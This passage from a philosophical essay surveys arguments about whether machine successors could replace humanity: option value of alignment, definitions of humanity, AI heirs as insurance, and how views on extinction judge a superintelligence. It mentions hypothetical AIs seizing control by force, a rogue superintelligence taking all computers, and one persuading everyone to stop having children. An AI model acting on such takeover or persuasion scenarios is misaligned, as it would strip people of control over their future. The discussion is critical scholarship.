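Someone who replied to Barnett said that utilitarians should support work on alignment because it keeps their options open. This is a good reason not to decide yet whether machines should succeed us. If we later learn that a certain kind of machine would make a wonderful successor, we can still step aside for it, but we can't take the universe back from a bad one.

The same formula gives the option's value. Suppose *c* is 60% and *v* is 2, so handing over now has an expected value of 1.2. If we could first find out whether the machines were conscious, and hand over only if they were, we would have a 60% chance of a future worth 2 and a 40% chance of keeping our own, worth 1, for an expected value of 1.6. So even someone who thinks the machines would probably do better than us has reason to wait.

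Barnett doesn't think waiting is neutral. While we wait, living people die and new humans replace them, and he thinks it arbitrary to base the decision on human values in particular. Waiting also helps only if those in charge would step aside when the evidence supported it. If there were only a one-in-four chance that they would, waiting would be worth 1.15 in the same example, less than handing over at once. But the difference is small, and it assumes that the other numbers are right.

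For this reason, Christiano also prefers AI that shares our aims, even if we knew how to build one that didn't share them but would probably be a good successor. He still thinks it is worth asking which AIs without our aims would be good successors, in case we can't build one that shares them. As an admittedly implausible example, he imagines simulating the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and then giving its members control of the real world. They wouldn't share all our values, but he finds the golden rule compelling, and if we were the simulated ones, we would want our makers to trust us. We could also try to check first whether they seemed likely to do the same for somebody else. One drawback is that a faithful simulation of evolution might contain as much suffering as the real thing.

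Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has published an argument for handing much of the future to AIs that aim at whatever is really good. The reasoning is that the future will probably fall far short of ideal otherwise, so such AIs would only have to improve on a mediocre alternative. The argument also suggests a bargain in which present human values would govern our own region of space, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. This would remove much of the scarcity that Shiller's case depends on. But the AIs would have to pursue the good and keep their side of the bargain, and we have no assurance that machines that take over by force would do either.

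### What counts as humanity surviving

Some people would say that humanity wouldn't have gone extinct if the machines were enough like us. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord says his use of the word should include any new moral agents we give rise to. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns disagrees with both in *‘Humanity’*, but she also doesn't think the mere survival of *Homo sapiens* would be enough for humanity to survive.

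She tests the simpler definition with three cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so that people live on without complex language, art or science. In the third, everybody leads a wretched life, for example under a brutal world government. She thinks humanity has ended in all three cases, even though *Homo sapiens* survives.

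If humanity consists of our abilities and achievements rather than our bodies, as these cases might suggest, it could survive without any humans, provided that uploaded minds or conscious AIs did science, made music and enjoyed their lives. Finneron-Burns thinks many people would resist this conclusion. She explains this with Williams's idea that something can matter to us without mattering to the cosmos. It matters to us that *humans* do these things, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, human extinction would be no better if intelligent life continued without us.

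Her third case is a problem for this definition. Suppose the brutal world government fell after eighty years and people began to flourish again. The definition would imply that humanity had gone extinct and then come back, but extinction is supposed to be permanent. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible period, in which its existence may have lost much of its value. We could say the same about the people who lose their reason, if they could be cured.

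Kinship also doesn't justify the last step. If I feel closer to my family than to my neighbours, I have a reason to want my family to survive, but not to think that once my family is gone, it makes no difference whether the neighbours live happily or die. Similarly, someone can deny that machines are human and still hope that, if humans can't survive, there will be happy machines after us.

People who agree that we should "prevent human extinction" may therefore want very different things. Someone who uses the phrase as Bostrom does could try to prevent extinction by building our replacements, while someone who uses it as Finneron-Burns does would think that doing so causes extinction.

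### Robots as an insurance policy

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose a more modest role for machine successors. They don't want machines to replace healthy humans. They want us to prepare artificial heirs in case climate change, a pandemic or something else finishes us off, so that some of what is valuable in human life can continue. Alexandre Erler replies to them in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*

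Erler first worries that the money and effort spent on machine successors would do more good if we spent them on staying alive. The plan might also fail if AI itself caused the disaster. A rogue superintelligence would probably take all the computers for its own purposes, including those meant to run our successors. Friendly machines strong enough to stop it from interfering should also be strong enough to stop it from killing us. But he accepts that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case, just as a careful driver may still buy life insurance.

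More importantly, he asks what the policy would be worth. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that our heirs might continue our memories, beliefs and desires without having any experiences. If Parfit was right that a person survives through the continuation of these states, and if memories and desires could exist without consciousness, we could survive human extinction as unconscious machines. Surviving in this way could even be good for us, if knowledge and satisfied desires benefit people who feel nothing.

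Erler finds this coherent but not persuasive. He asks how many of us would accept many extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even while writing brilliant books or playing the piano superbly. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human, making endless progress in their fields with no conscious being to notice. It is hard to see much value in that world. A mathematician might still prefer it to an empty one if the machines proved her conjecture, but her preference seems to have little point if nobody would ever understand the proof.

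Erler thinks the proposal would be much stronger if the heirs were conscious. They might even be us, if people could move from their bodies into machines. He calls this a "benign" form of extinction, because the species would disappear without losing its members. So his objection depends on *c*. Anyone who wants to insure the value of human life in this way has to learn how to make a conscious machine and how to tell that it is conscious.

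### Extinction by superintelligence on three views

In 2025, Émile Torres set out how three families of views would judge a superintelligence that killed everyone. On all three, the catastrophe gets worse with each death. Equivalence views count only the harm of going extinct, so the catastrophe stops getting worse when the last person dies. Further-loss views also count the lost future, so it suddenly gets much worse at that point. On pro-extinctionist views, things improve once nobody is left.

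All three views can condemn the killing. Torres, who mostly accepts an equivalence view, stresses how much harm the killing itself would involve. We can't really imagine eight billion deaths, and the victims might suffer extra despair from knowing that nobody would be left to mourn them or carry on. Pro-extinctionists such as David Benatar mostly want humanity to end through people choosing not to have children. A few radical environmentalists are exceptions and have called for mass murder.

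The views lead to different verdicts when nobody uses force. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last humans die about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would have no objection if nobody suffered or died early. A pro-extinctionist would be pleased. A further-loss theorist would still think it a tragedy, and perhaps a far greater one than all the deaths in a violent takeover.

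Machines might supply some of what a further-loss theorist would miss, such as happy lives, scientific discoveries and perhaps the final value that Frick finds in humanity. Torres notes that many further-loss theorists define humanity broadly enough to include such machines, but mainly considers the case in which the machines have no moral value and the loss is therefore complete. Barnett's argument is about all the other cases, in which a further-loss view may support or oppose the machines.

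Conscious successors should trouble pro-extinctionists as well. Someone who wants humanity to end because human lives contain too much suffering has no reason to be pleased if a trillion suffering machines take our place. An environmentalist who wants humans gone to protect the forests would be no happier if a superintelligence destroyed them for their atoms. These people want an empty planet or a wild one, and AI succession would produce neither. An equivalence theorist would also have to care about machines that suffered, unless she thought only human suffering counts.

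Vilaça has since published a response to Torres that draws on *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, a paper he wrote with Nicholas Agar. The paper applies the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to events as well as people. Its main example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Agar and Vilaça accept that superintelligent machines are possible but leave open how much we should worry about them.

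A threat can get more attention than it deserves because it makes a good story. A slow failure of harvests is less dramatic than a war with robots, but might be more likely to kill us. Torres can agree with this, having said that the scenario of a murderous superintelligence is meant to test moral views and was not chosen because it is likely. The probabilities affect whether we should spend more on harvests than on AI, but not whether happy machines would make up for our absence, which we could also ask about Williams's aliens.
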